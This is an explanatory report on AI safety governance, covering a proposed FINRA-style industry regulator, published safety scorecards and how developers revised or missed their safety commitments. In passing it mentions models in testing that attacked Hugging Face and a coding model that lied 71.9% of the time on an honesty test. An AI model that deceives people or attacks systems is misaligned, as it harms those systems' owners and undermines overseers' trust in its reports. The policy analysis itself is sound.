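Disclosure can therefore help reputation to work by raising *p*. Precise wording also helps, because outsiders can then tell when a company has broken its word. But if skipping the test risked $1 billion of damage to other people, that sum would enter the calculation only so far as the damage made the scandal worse. Liability would add the damage itself, which is Pascal's point. *L* also varies a lot between companies. It may be large for one that recruits people by promising to be careful, and close to zero for one whose owner enjoys fighting with the press.

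On this reasoning, most of the companies will probably hire auditors by 31 December, or soon after, to avoid embarrassment. Hiring an auditor is cheap, and a company would look bad if it were the only one of the six without one. Publicity will do much less to make the audits thorough, because a thorough audit could delay a valuable model and few outsiders could tell it from a superficial one.

### An industry regulator for AI

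Two weeks before the accord, CNN reported that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the talks to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis proposed a body led by the United States and modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA.

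FINRA is a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers and is funded mainly by their fees, but much of its authority comes from law. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has to belong to it. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and hears appeals against its decisions. The table shows FINRA's answers to the four questions and what an AI body would need to match them.

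| Question | FINRA | What an AI body would need |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask? | Its staff can require firms to produce records and their employees to testify | The right to question a developer at any time, including during training and testing |
| What may they see? | Firms' books, messages and trading records | Unreleased models, logs of what they did, and full test results |
| Who judges? | Hearing panels, which include people from the industry, with appeals to the government | Judges whom no developer employs or pays directly, applying published standards |
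| What follows? | Fines, suspension or expulsion | The power to stop a release, and penalties that a company cannot avoid by resigning |

The last requirement is the hardest for a voluntary body. A stockbroker that FINRA expels generally has to stop dealing with the public. An AI company that left a voluntary body could go on selling its models, and the body would lose all influence over it. The body would therefore have to treat its most powerful members gently. Private contracts can sometimes replace the law here. Shops follow the payment card industry's security rules because a shop that doesn't may have to pay penalties or lose the ability to take cards. Large customers, insurers or suppliers of computing power could likewise refuse to deal with AI companies outside the body, if enough of them agreed and competition law allowed it.

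Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Bogen's list includes standards of measurement, ways to tell the relevant outsiders when a model fails, a duty to fix the faults, and a clear division of responsibilities. Without these, testing could become "a checkbox exercise". Timing also matters, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, and a body that looked at models only just before release might have been too late.

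Finding judges whom everybody trusts would be difficult. Olson writes that many safety research organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff, use AI models for their analysis free of charge, and take money from funders focused on existential risk. Anthropic has suggested METR as a possible evaluator, but according to Olson, industry sceptics think financial and personal ties between the two would rule METR out for Anthropic's competitors. In September, Musk suggested instead that leading American and Chinese companies test one another's models before release. Rivals have the skill and the motive to find faults. But they also have reason to exaggerate what they find, or to go easy on a competitor that will soon be testing them, and each would get a close look at the others' unreleased work.

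The body could also be too strict in the wrong places. White House adviser David Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could lock in their lead. A standards body run by the same companies could have a similar effect if it demanded tests that only a rich developer could afford. FINRA addresses this problem by submitting its rules for government approval. An AI body could also give seats to small developers, customers and independent scientists, but someone other than its largest members would have to choose who fills those seats.

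None of the December deadlines requires the companies to create such a body. They agreed in September to meet regularly about standards, though, and Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the task force will now communicate with them through the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group. Those meetings could lead to a regulator. Olson cites Meta's Oversight Board as a warning, calling the board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about what people may post, "largely toothless". Olson adds that self-regulation has worked in plenty of industries but has a mixed record in technology.

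## Can outsiders judge a developer from its documents?

Where no regulator can demand answers, outsiders have to judge AI developers mainly by what the companies publish. Careful readers can learn a good deal this way, such as whether a company has a safety framework, how specific it is, and whether the latest system card leaves out something the previous one included. They usually cannot tell whether the measures a company describes work, and they learn very little about how secure its model weights are.

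Few people have time to read all these documents, so several groups of researchers publish scorecards. They choose indicators, collect evidence about each company, decide how much the evidence should count, and combine the results into a score or grade. Different choices at these steps can change which company ranks first.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, quoting the commitments word for word. The commitment to protect model weights became three indicators, on secure storage, insider threats and limited access.

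The researchers looked for evidence in documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024, such as blog posts, system cards and safety policies. They ignored leaks and press reports, so each company controlled its own score by deciding what to publish. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies one or zero on every indicator, making 480 judgements each. They agreed on 363 (about 76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

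The 76% agreement rate is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The team awarded about half of the available points, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree about half the time. The researchers attributed many of the disagreements to the vague wording of the commitments.

For example, the companies had promised to empower their "trust and safety teams". The researchers decided that a company had to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or real authority. Only Google and Inflection passed. OpenAI failed because the researchers found no mention of a trust and safety team. It had recently formed its Safety and Security Committee, which another reader might reasonably have counted.

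The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had signed more than a year before it. The top six scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group through which the White House task force now deals with companies.

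The ranking depends partly on how the researchers added up the points. Every indicator counts equally, so public reporting, with seven indicators, counts more than twice as much as the security of weights, with three. If the eight commitments counted equally instead, Microsoft would overtake Google, 74% to 72%.

The researchers also gave full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound to companies whose main models produce neither, including Anthropic and Nvidia. Partly for this reason, labelling had the highest average score of any commitment, at 92%. The eight companies whose main models do produce images or sound averaged 84%.

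Some companies had already declared their commitments fulfilled, but Wang and colleagues didn't always accept this. Meta had promised to share information with other companies and governments, and argued that it had done so by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues counted that material as public reporting but wanted evidence that Meta had also shared more than it published. They preferred Anthropic's web page, which lists what the company has done to meet each of its voluntary commitments. The page is still the company's own account, but readers can see which action is supposed to satisfy which promise.

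### The security score

The 16 companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the researchers report an average score of 17%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each got two of the three possible points (one for each indicator), Amazon and Google got one each, and the other 11 companies got none.

In their results section they instead give 22.9%, or 11 points out of 48. The extra three points are Palantir's. As far as the researchers knew, Palantir did not develop frontier models, and in their detailed tables they gave it all three security points by default. In their text, however, they list it among the 11 companies with zero, which accounts for the lower figure, and state that no company got full marks.

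The 17% figure is the better summary of what companies disclosed, because Palantir got its points without disclosing anything about security. Leaving Palantir out gives 8 points out of 45, or 18%. The overall average is about 53% with or without Palantir's three points, but Palantir's own score drops from 47% to 37% without them.

A zero means the researchers did not find enough public evidence. The company may have no protection, or it may have excellent protection that it doesn't describe. It may also have published a description that the researchers missed or considered too vague. Salesforce had reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for them because it was unclear whether they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Anthropic got no point for limiting access to its weights because its policy described tools for managing access but did not specifically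 mention weights. That zero doesn't show that any Anthropic employee could copy the model.

A point is limited evidence too. OpenAI got one for describing AccessManager, an internal service that controls who can reach sensitive resources, including model weights. The researchers could not check how well the service worked or how many people it gave access.

The indicators measure openness about security, so readers who treat them as a measure of security itself could rank two companies in the wrong order. A company with valuable weights and superb defences scores zero out of three if it publishes nothing about those defences. Another could score three out of three by confidently describing its insider-threat programme, its weight storage and its list of people with access on its website. It would get that score even if the programme were neglected, the storage badly configured and the list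 loosely enforced, which would make it a much more attractive target for a thief than the first company.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is a broader scorecard. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators about their *foundation models*, the large general-purpose models on which many products depend. Of the indicators, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, such as data, human labour and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and 36 concern how people use it and how the company responds to problems.

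The researchers asked 23 companies to report on all 100 indicators, and seven agreed. The team used public documents to write reports on another six, because leaving out companies such as Anthropic and xAI would have made the index much less useful. Two people scored each report separately and agreed on 89% of the judgements, nearly four-fifths of the way from chance agreement to perfect agreement. This suggests that the indicators were clearer than those taken from the White House text. The companies then saw their draft scores and could reply.

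IBM scored 95 out of 100, the highest in the history of the index. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored 72, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs scored 66. No other company reached 50. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. Midjourney and xAI came last with 14 each.

Only a small part of the index deals directly with safety. Five indicators cover risks and five cover the safeguards built into the model, while 12 cover how the company acquired its training data. A company can gain points by disclosing how much water it used in training, and IBM gained one by estimating that its Granite model cost $10 million to build. This information is useful to customers, competitors and environmental researchers, but it doesn't show whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

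The index also gives no more weight to disclosures about more powerful models. Wan and colleagues note that companies disclose the least about computing power for the models that probably used the most of it. A developer can therefore score high by being open about a modest model, while the companies with the most to explain get middling scores.

### Why the average fell

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The index used a different set of companies and questions in 2025, so the drop does not by itself show that the typical company had become far more secretive. Readers can separate some of the causes using the scores that Wan and colleagues report and the summary in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) from Stanford CRFM, the research centre that runs the index.

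| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 14 companies scored in 2024 | 58 |
| The nine of them that returned in 2025, using their 2024 scores | About 55 |
| The same nine, using their 2025 scores | 49 |
| All 13 companies scored in 2025, including four newcomers | 41 |

About 3 points of the fall came from losing five companies that had scored higher, on average, than those that stayed. Roughly 8 points, or half the total, came from adding Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged below 22. The average for the nine returning companies fell by only about 6 points.

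Harder questions explain some of those 6 points. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were revised and nine were unchanged. In earlier years, a company could gain a point by describing its model as capable of "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had deliberately trained into the model.

But some companies withdrew information. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta had published a technical report on Llama 2 but not on Llama 4, and its score dropped by 29 points. Mistral's score dropped by 37 points, but this is harder to interpret because Mistral had changed from an open model to a closed one and had not filled in a report this time.

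The average also doesn't show two large improvements. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, even though the questions were harder. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and AI21 Labs each lost fewer than ten points. Overall, a few big companies became much less open, two smaller competitors in this market became much more open, and most of the rest changed little.

### Test results that outsiders cannot repeat

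The index contains some of the best evidence on how much readers can learn about a developer from its documents. Of the 13 companies, 12 published results showing what their models could do, but only two published the code and instructions needed to repeat the tests. No company disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, so readers could not tell how much of a model's performance came from memorized answers.

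Companies disclosed even less about risks. Four companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published the results of risk tests when they released their models, and only IBM gave outsiders enough information to repeat the tests. Three companies published evidence of how well their safeguards worked, but outsiders could not reproduce any of it. Wan and colleagues point out that good results on capability tests help a company sell its model, while disclosing risks could help people who sue it.

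For most models, then, outsiders can read that a safeguard exists and perhaps which danger it addresses, but they have to rely on the company's account of whether it works. This is the difference between a useful and a replicable description of a monitor, covered in the discussion of Cotra's proposals, and most companies had not reached even the useful level.

The companies did better on an indicator about model theft, which measures whether a company discloses how it prevents people from stealing or leaking its weights. Eight of the 13 companies got the point. The index's published subtotals show that they were AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer. Of the five that did not, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta let anyone download the assessed model's weights, so they had no need to protect them from theft. Midjourney and xAI keep their weights private, so their lack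 of disclosure is harder to justify.

This looks like a big improvement on the White House scorecard, on which IBM, for example, had no points for security. The comparison is rough, because the index has one indicator on security and Wang's team had three. But Wan and colleagues report that their index led some companies to disclose measures they had not previously made public. Like Wang's team, they think companies can do this with little or no loss of security. However, companies earn the point by describing their measures, which Wan's team did not test.

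Even specialists miss things that companies have published. For the six companies that did not fill in reports, the researchers spent weeks searching by hand, and an AI agent searched the same sources. On average, the agent found additional relevant information on 13 of the 100 indicators for each company, and on eight it missed something the researchers had found. A journalist or legislative assistant with only an afternoon would miss much more. Better search tools should reduce this problem, but the agent also returned a lot of irrelevant material, and experts had to decide what counted.

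### Grades from a panel of experts

The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) tries to judge both how much companies publish and how responsibly they behave. It is produced by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. *Existential safety* means preparing for AI that could match or exceed human abilities and escape human control.

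The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026. Besides company documents, they used independent tests of the models, press reports and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best. The institute set no fixed weights, so reviewers could differ in how much importance they gave to outside testing and to the company's own tests. It averaged the reviewers' grades within each area and then averaged the six areas.

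Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4). OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) got a C, and Meta (1.32) got a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The letter grades exaggerate some small differences in score. A C+ starts at 2.3 and the institute appears to round down, so OpenAI's 2.28 became a C. With another 0.02 points, OpenAI would have kept the C+ it received in the previous edition.

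The institute keeps the individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell when reviewers strongly disagreed about a company. A C average could come from two Cs or from a B and a D. Wang and colleagues published all 480 of their judgements with reasons, so an outsider can find Palantir's three points and recalculate the average without them. Yes-or-no questions are cruder than expert grades, but critics can check the answers more easily.

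The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because companies rarely disclose this. It looks instead at how they assess cybersecurity risks involving their models, so a company with poorly protected weights could still get a good grade. The institute also cannot verify companies' individual claims and has to assume that their official reports are true, which it calls a significant limitation when the stakes are so high.

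In some cases, evidence from outside the companies reveals what their documents leave out. The transparency index has an indicator for whether a company discloses a policy that protects whistleblowers. The institute has three indicators, covering how public the policy is, how good it is, and whether staff can safely use it. Meta's policy scored reasonably well for quality, but the institute concluded that Meta had undermined it by suppressing dissent, including by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

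For safety frameworks, the institute borrowed its indicators from SaferAI, a non-profit that publishes its own ratings of these documents. The institute also built its evidence on SaferAI's, but its own reviewers decided the grades. The indicators cover whether a company looks for risks systematically, turns its risk tolerance into measurable thresholds, plans adequate safeguards, and makes particular people responsible. These are sensible criteria for judging a plan, but a company could get a good rating for its plan and then fail to carry it out.

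Anthropic's B- was the highest grade for a framework. The institute complained that some frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides, and reviewers criticised leading companies for weakening their pledges to pause. Outsiders could make all of these criticisms from the documents alone, since missing thresholds and changed wording are visible in the text. They would need other evidence to know whether people inside a company follow the thresholds it has set.

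### Why the same company gets different scores

The table shows how some companies did on the three scorecards.

| Company | White House commitments, documents to December 2024 | Transparency index, December 2025 | Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 46 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 35 | C |
| Google | 77% | 41 | C |
| Meta | 67% | 31 | D+ |
| Microsoft | 73% | Declined to take part | Not graded |
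| IBM | 53% | 95 | Not graded |
| DeepSeek | Not a signatory | 32 | F |
| Mistral | Not a signatory | 18 | F |
| xAI | Not a signatory | 14 | F |

All three scorecards include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Meta comes last of the four each time, and Anthropic comes first or second. The researchers asked very different questions, so this agreement is some reason to trust the general picture.

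OpenAI's position varies more. It led on the White House commitments, largely because it had published detailed reports of red-teaming and agreed to give the American AI safety institute access to its models. It also did fairly well on similar questions about risk in the transparency index, but it lost nearly all the points for data and computing power. It satisfied at most three of the 34 indicators on what went into the model.

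IBM, by contrast, came first on the transparency index, with a score of 95, because it published an unusual amount about how it built its model. But on the White House scorecard it got no points for red-teaming, protecting weights or rewarding outsiders who find flaws. A customer worried about copyright would learn more from the index, and one worried about safety testing would want to look at the zeros on the scorecard, though IBM may have done more since 2024.

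Scores also go out of date. The White House scorecard appeared in August 2025 but used evidence only up to December 2024, and the transparency index took a year to produce. Companies have since replaced the models that both describe. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place between the latest two editions of the Safety Index, so an old score may be unfair to a company that has improved.

An overall score also lets good conduct in one area make up for bad conduct in another. In the transparency index, disclosing the training budget counts as much as disclosing measures against model theft. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Their rule was to credit companies for constructive steps even if other conduct worked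 against those steps. This kept the scoring consistent, but a parent might care more about everything a company does that affects children. Readers with a particular question will usually learn more from the indicator closest to it than from the total.

### Who makes the scorecards

Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani helped write both the White House scorecard and the transparency index, and the scorecard borrowed its method from the index. Agreement between the two about a company is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent assessments would be. Likewise, a high rating from SaferAI and a high grade for safety frameworks from the Future of Life Institute would be partly the same judgement, since they use the same indicators and overlapping evidence.

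The transparency index is unusually open about its conflicts of interest. Klyman joined Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores, and took no further part. Three of the other researchers had worked or interned at Google or Meta, and one of them also co-founded an AI company that the index does not cover. The Stanford centre that houses the index has partnerships with Google and IBM. Wan and colleagues state that these ties did not affect the results. Bias towards IBM, which ranked first, would have been hard to hide because anyone can check the company's disclosures against the indicators.

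Reviewers' opinions could more easily affect the Safety Index, because the reviewers chose their own weights and keep their grades private. They include Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and several scientists known for their work on the dangers of AI. Reviewers with other views might have graded the companies less harshly on existential safety, where the highest grade was a D+. But choosing such reviewers might have meant choosing people with less expertise, since many who have studied the subject closely are worried about it.

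Some indicators build a point of view into the grade more directly. One records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. A company could publish everything about its safety practices and still reject that statement. Another records whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Both are reasonable to report, but readers who disagree with the institute's aims may prefer to use the six separate grades and form their own overall judgment.

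### Whether companies respond to being scored

In 2024, the transparency index began asking companies to submit reports instead of relying on what researchers could find. On average, the companies published new information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators. AI21 Labs, Writer and the German company Aleph Alpha each got roughly half of their points from new information. Some companies set up internal procedures to prepare their reports.

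This is good evidence that being scored can change what companies publish, because the information appeared in reports they wrote for the index. Most of it concerned data workers, computing power and the enforcement of rules for users. Some of it was easy to give, such as statements that companies had not used human labour to create training data. The index had much less effect on what outsiders could learn about dangerous capabilities.

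The 2025 edition also suggests that outsiders learn more about a company by asking it questions than by reading what it has published. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the six that did not averaged 25. Secretive companies are also less likely to write a report, which explains part of the gap. But some information, such as how a company organises the staff who build its model, is rarely public until somebody asks for it. Companies then corrected mistakes and added details in conversations about their draft scores, which raised the average by almost ten more points.

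Companies can also learn how to satisfy the scorers. In 2025 the researchers gave examples of good disclosures, and nearly all of IBM's answers followed the same format. IBM filled the format with real information, and standard answers make companies easier to compare, though a company could also use the format to collect points with little effort. The greater danger is that companies will disclose what is on the scorers' list and ignore important questions that nobody thought to include.

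The pressure on companies to disclose seems to have weakened. According to Stanford CRFM, 74% of the companies the researchers contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, but only 30% did in 2025. One company explained that it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said it was too busy. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the energy use and carbon emissions of its training. It did not do so in 2025 but still came third that year.

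Wan and colleagues suspect that the biggest companies want to avoid the bottom of the table but have little reason to aim for the top. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle. The three top scorers sell mainly to other businesses, which may demand more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their products. If so, developers that sell to businesses are rewarded for openness, though developers generally aren't. The evidence is thin, because Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses and scored only 39.

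A scorecard can have an effect through other people, such as campaigners, even if the companies ignore it. Wang and colleagues describe Kogen's research on an older index, in which the group Ranking Digital Rights scored technology and telecommunications companies on how they treated users' rights. Kogen interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups and concluded that the index had helped campaigners by giving them clear, newsworthy information. A campaigner meeting a legislator can quote "11 of 16 companies" far more easily than 16 safety policies.

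Poor scores put less pressure on a company that doesn't mind being last. In 2026, xAI failed to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time since the index began, and its grade fell from a D to an F.

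## Do published commitments hold when they become costly?

A scorecard records what a company has published by a certain date. But the main promises in a safety framework apply later, when a model turns out to be dangerous or its safety report isn't ready on launch day, and keeping the promise means losing time to a rival. Several such moments have come. Companies kept some promises despite the disadvantage, kept others late, revised some shortly before they would have applied, and dropped a few altogether.

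### Late and missing documents

In 2023, Google, OpenAI and other companies promised the White House that they would publish safety reports for "all new significant model public releases". Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available, but the commitment has no exception for experimental releases. British lawmakers later took up the delay, during which nobody outside Google could read the test results.

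OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. It told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate one. Whether this broke the 2023 promise depends on whether "frontier" means the frontier in 2023 or the frontier at the time of release. GPT-4.1 was more capable than GPT-4, which the commitment gives as an example, but by 2025 OpenAI had stronger models of its own. Both readings are defensible, and the commitment left OpenAI to choose between them at launch, when the second reading spared it the work of producing a system card.

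xAI had promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework before the French summit of February 2025. That month it published a draft made up largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the records of the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to these policies. xAI gave itself three more months to revise the draft. TechCrunch noted in May that the new date had passed without any acknowledgement on the company's official channels. The fuller version came out in August, six months after the Seoul deadline.

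In the August version, xAI made an unusually clear commitment not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably a bigger danger when the model carries out tasks by itself, as coding models do. Outsiders could see the conflict because xAI had published a number. It would have been harder to see if xAI had promised only to "take honesty seriously".

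Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about evaluations, Google first said that its earlier ones still applied because Deep Think ran on the older model, then added that it had done further evaluations and found the model safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model. Google may well have kept its promise to evaluate, but if the inference is right, its first answer was wrong and users had a new frontier model for a week before they could read about its risks.

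Anthropic itself reported the smallest lapse on record. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit in its policy, and that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk minimal and extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed testing. That reason is sensible, but the longer limit also made another missed deadline much less likely even if testing got no faster.

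### A security standard revised eight days before it applied

Until 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", including attempts by its own employees. Until May 2025, the only insiders the policy explicitly excluded from this requirement were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled engineer working for a foreign intelligence service.

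On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people who have standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. On 22 May it released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it switched on ASL-3 protections.

Anthropic called the revision "minor" and explained it in the policy's change log. It said the danger at this level was that many amateurs would get help with weapons, and that they were more likely to get it by tricking the model than by using a stolen copy. It also said that relatively few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk. In *Activating ASL-3 protections*, Anthropic promised to keep improving its defences against sophisticated insiders.

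The argument about amateurs is reasonable, but the definition of "sophisticated" is odd because it depends on access rather than skill. An ordinary employee who is allowed to request access for an afternoon counts as sophisticated. The policy does not give the number of such people. It still requires Anthropic to stop criminal gangs, but a gang can hijack an employee's account, and defences that would not stop the employee may not stop the gang either.

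The timing raises the question of whether Anthropic could have met the old standard. If it could, it had little reason to change the wording that week, unless it was relying on temporary measures that were too expensive to keep or had simply noticed that the text was unclear. Holden Karnofsky, who advised on the policy inside the company, offers some support for the last explanation in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He recalls that some people thought ASL-3 meant that even technical staff with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, while others assumed a lower bar. He considers the higher bar unrealistic in the time available. So Anthropic probably met the new standard and would have failed the old one on its stricter reading. Outsiders cannot settle the question, because only Anthropic knows what its defences were on 13 May.

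Another promise lapsed at about the same time. In 2023 Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that it would never build a model without knowing what the next level of danger required. It reached ASL-3 with ASL-4 still largely undefined. A spokesperson told Obsolete, for *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. But the change log for March 2025 records a decision "not to maintain" a commitment of this kind, because it added needless complexity. Anthropic therefore seems to have withdrawn the promise in public seven weeks before it would have come due, though few people outside the company would have noticed.

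### The promise to pause

These changes were small compared with the one on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. Since 2023 the policy had centred on a promise to pause if a model reached a dangerous level of ability before the matching safeguards were ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the first version, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. The table compares the last version before the change with version 3.0.

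| Situation | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The general promise | "Not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards keep risks "below acceptable levels" | To carry out its own safety plans whatever rivals do; stricter measures become recommendations for the whole industry |
| A model in training outgrows the company's security | "We will pause training" until the ASL-3 security standard is in place | No general duty to pause |
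| Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model | The same rule as always | It will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All close competitors have strong safety measures | The same rule as always | It will delay as needed until it at least matches them |
| A careless rival is close behind or ahead | Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", but must admit the overall risk and press the US government to act | No duty to delay; if the rival's conduct is a major reason for going ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report |
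| Defence of weights against state attackers | Required, at a minimum, once AI dramatically speeds up AI progress | Recommended for the industry |

Anthropic did not weaken its existing safeguards, and it added the risk reports and the roadmap. It mainly gave up a promise about the future. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it could lower if rivals were careless, and now starts from a lower one that it will raise if rivals are careful or far behind.

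The fifth row is the most likely to matter. Frontier companies are usually within months of one another, and at least one of them will usually be less careful than Anthropic would like. The new policy allows Anthropic to continue in that situation. Anthropic also concedes that it often "will not have enough information" to know which situation it is in.

The promises in the third and fourth rows apply only to "highly capable" models, currently defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. That threshold is no longer remote. In the private version of its August risk report, Anthropic's central estimate was that AI was speeding up its research by slightly less than a factor of two. The July 2026 version of the policy still includes the appendix on competitors, so Anthropic may soon have to decide whether it is "in the lead".

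A smaller change affects how much notice Anthropic gives before revising the policy. Anthropic used to promise to publish a new version "before any changes take effect", which guaranteed very little notice. Version 3.0 guarantees none, because it allows Anthropic to publish on the day the changes take effect.

### How other companies' promises depend on rivals

Even before version 3.0, Anthropic's policy made the company's safeguards depend on what others did. The original version had an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor close to causing a global catastrophe. According to GovAI, the second version widened this to cover any developer about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The wider exception was in a footnote, and many readers seem to have missed it.

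OpenAI added a similar clause to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Outsiders could check at least the public acknowledgement. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 was looser. The company presented its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and said that Google's adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

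In its 2025 framework, Meta built a comparison with other models into the threshold, which depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. Once a rival has released a model that gives the same help, Meta's model can fall below the threshold even if its capabilities haven't changed.

Each clause makes some sense alone. If a dangerous ability is already freely available, one company's refusal to supply it protects nobody. But one company's use of its clause can also trigger another's. If one company relaxes its safeguards because it believes a foreign rival is careless, a second can cite the first as a reason to relax its own, and a third can cite both. All three would then have weaker safeguards than they published, without any of them having broken a promise. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the company it is responding to would slow this process,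 but three companies could each stay slightly more protective than the next and still end up with much weaker safeguards than they began with.

### The argument over dropping the pause

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. They called this "moving goalpost" and argued that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* cautions that the institute has long wanted aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its worries. That is a reason to discount the harshness of the grades, but not the finding about the pledges, which anyone can check by comparing two versions of a document.

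Anthropic defends the change on three grounds. First, if a careful company stops and careless ones don't, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Second, the highest safeguards may be more than any single company can achieve. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Third, governments have not intervened as Anthropic had hoped when it wrote the first policy.

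Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also argues that commitments that are too hard to keep threaten the honesty of the assessments meant to trigger them. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made any unreasonable judgements as a result, but he wanted to remove the temptation.

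This is the strongest argument for the revision, and it comes from someone who felt the pressure himself. The revision doesn't remove the problem, though, because the new policy still has consequences for a "highly capable" model, including outside review when the public report is heavily redacted. The developer still has a reason to report that a model falls just short, but a weaker one, since the consequences are less burdensome.

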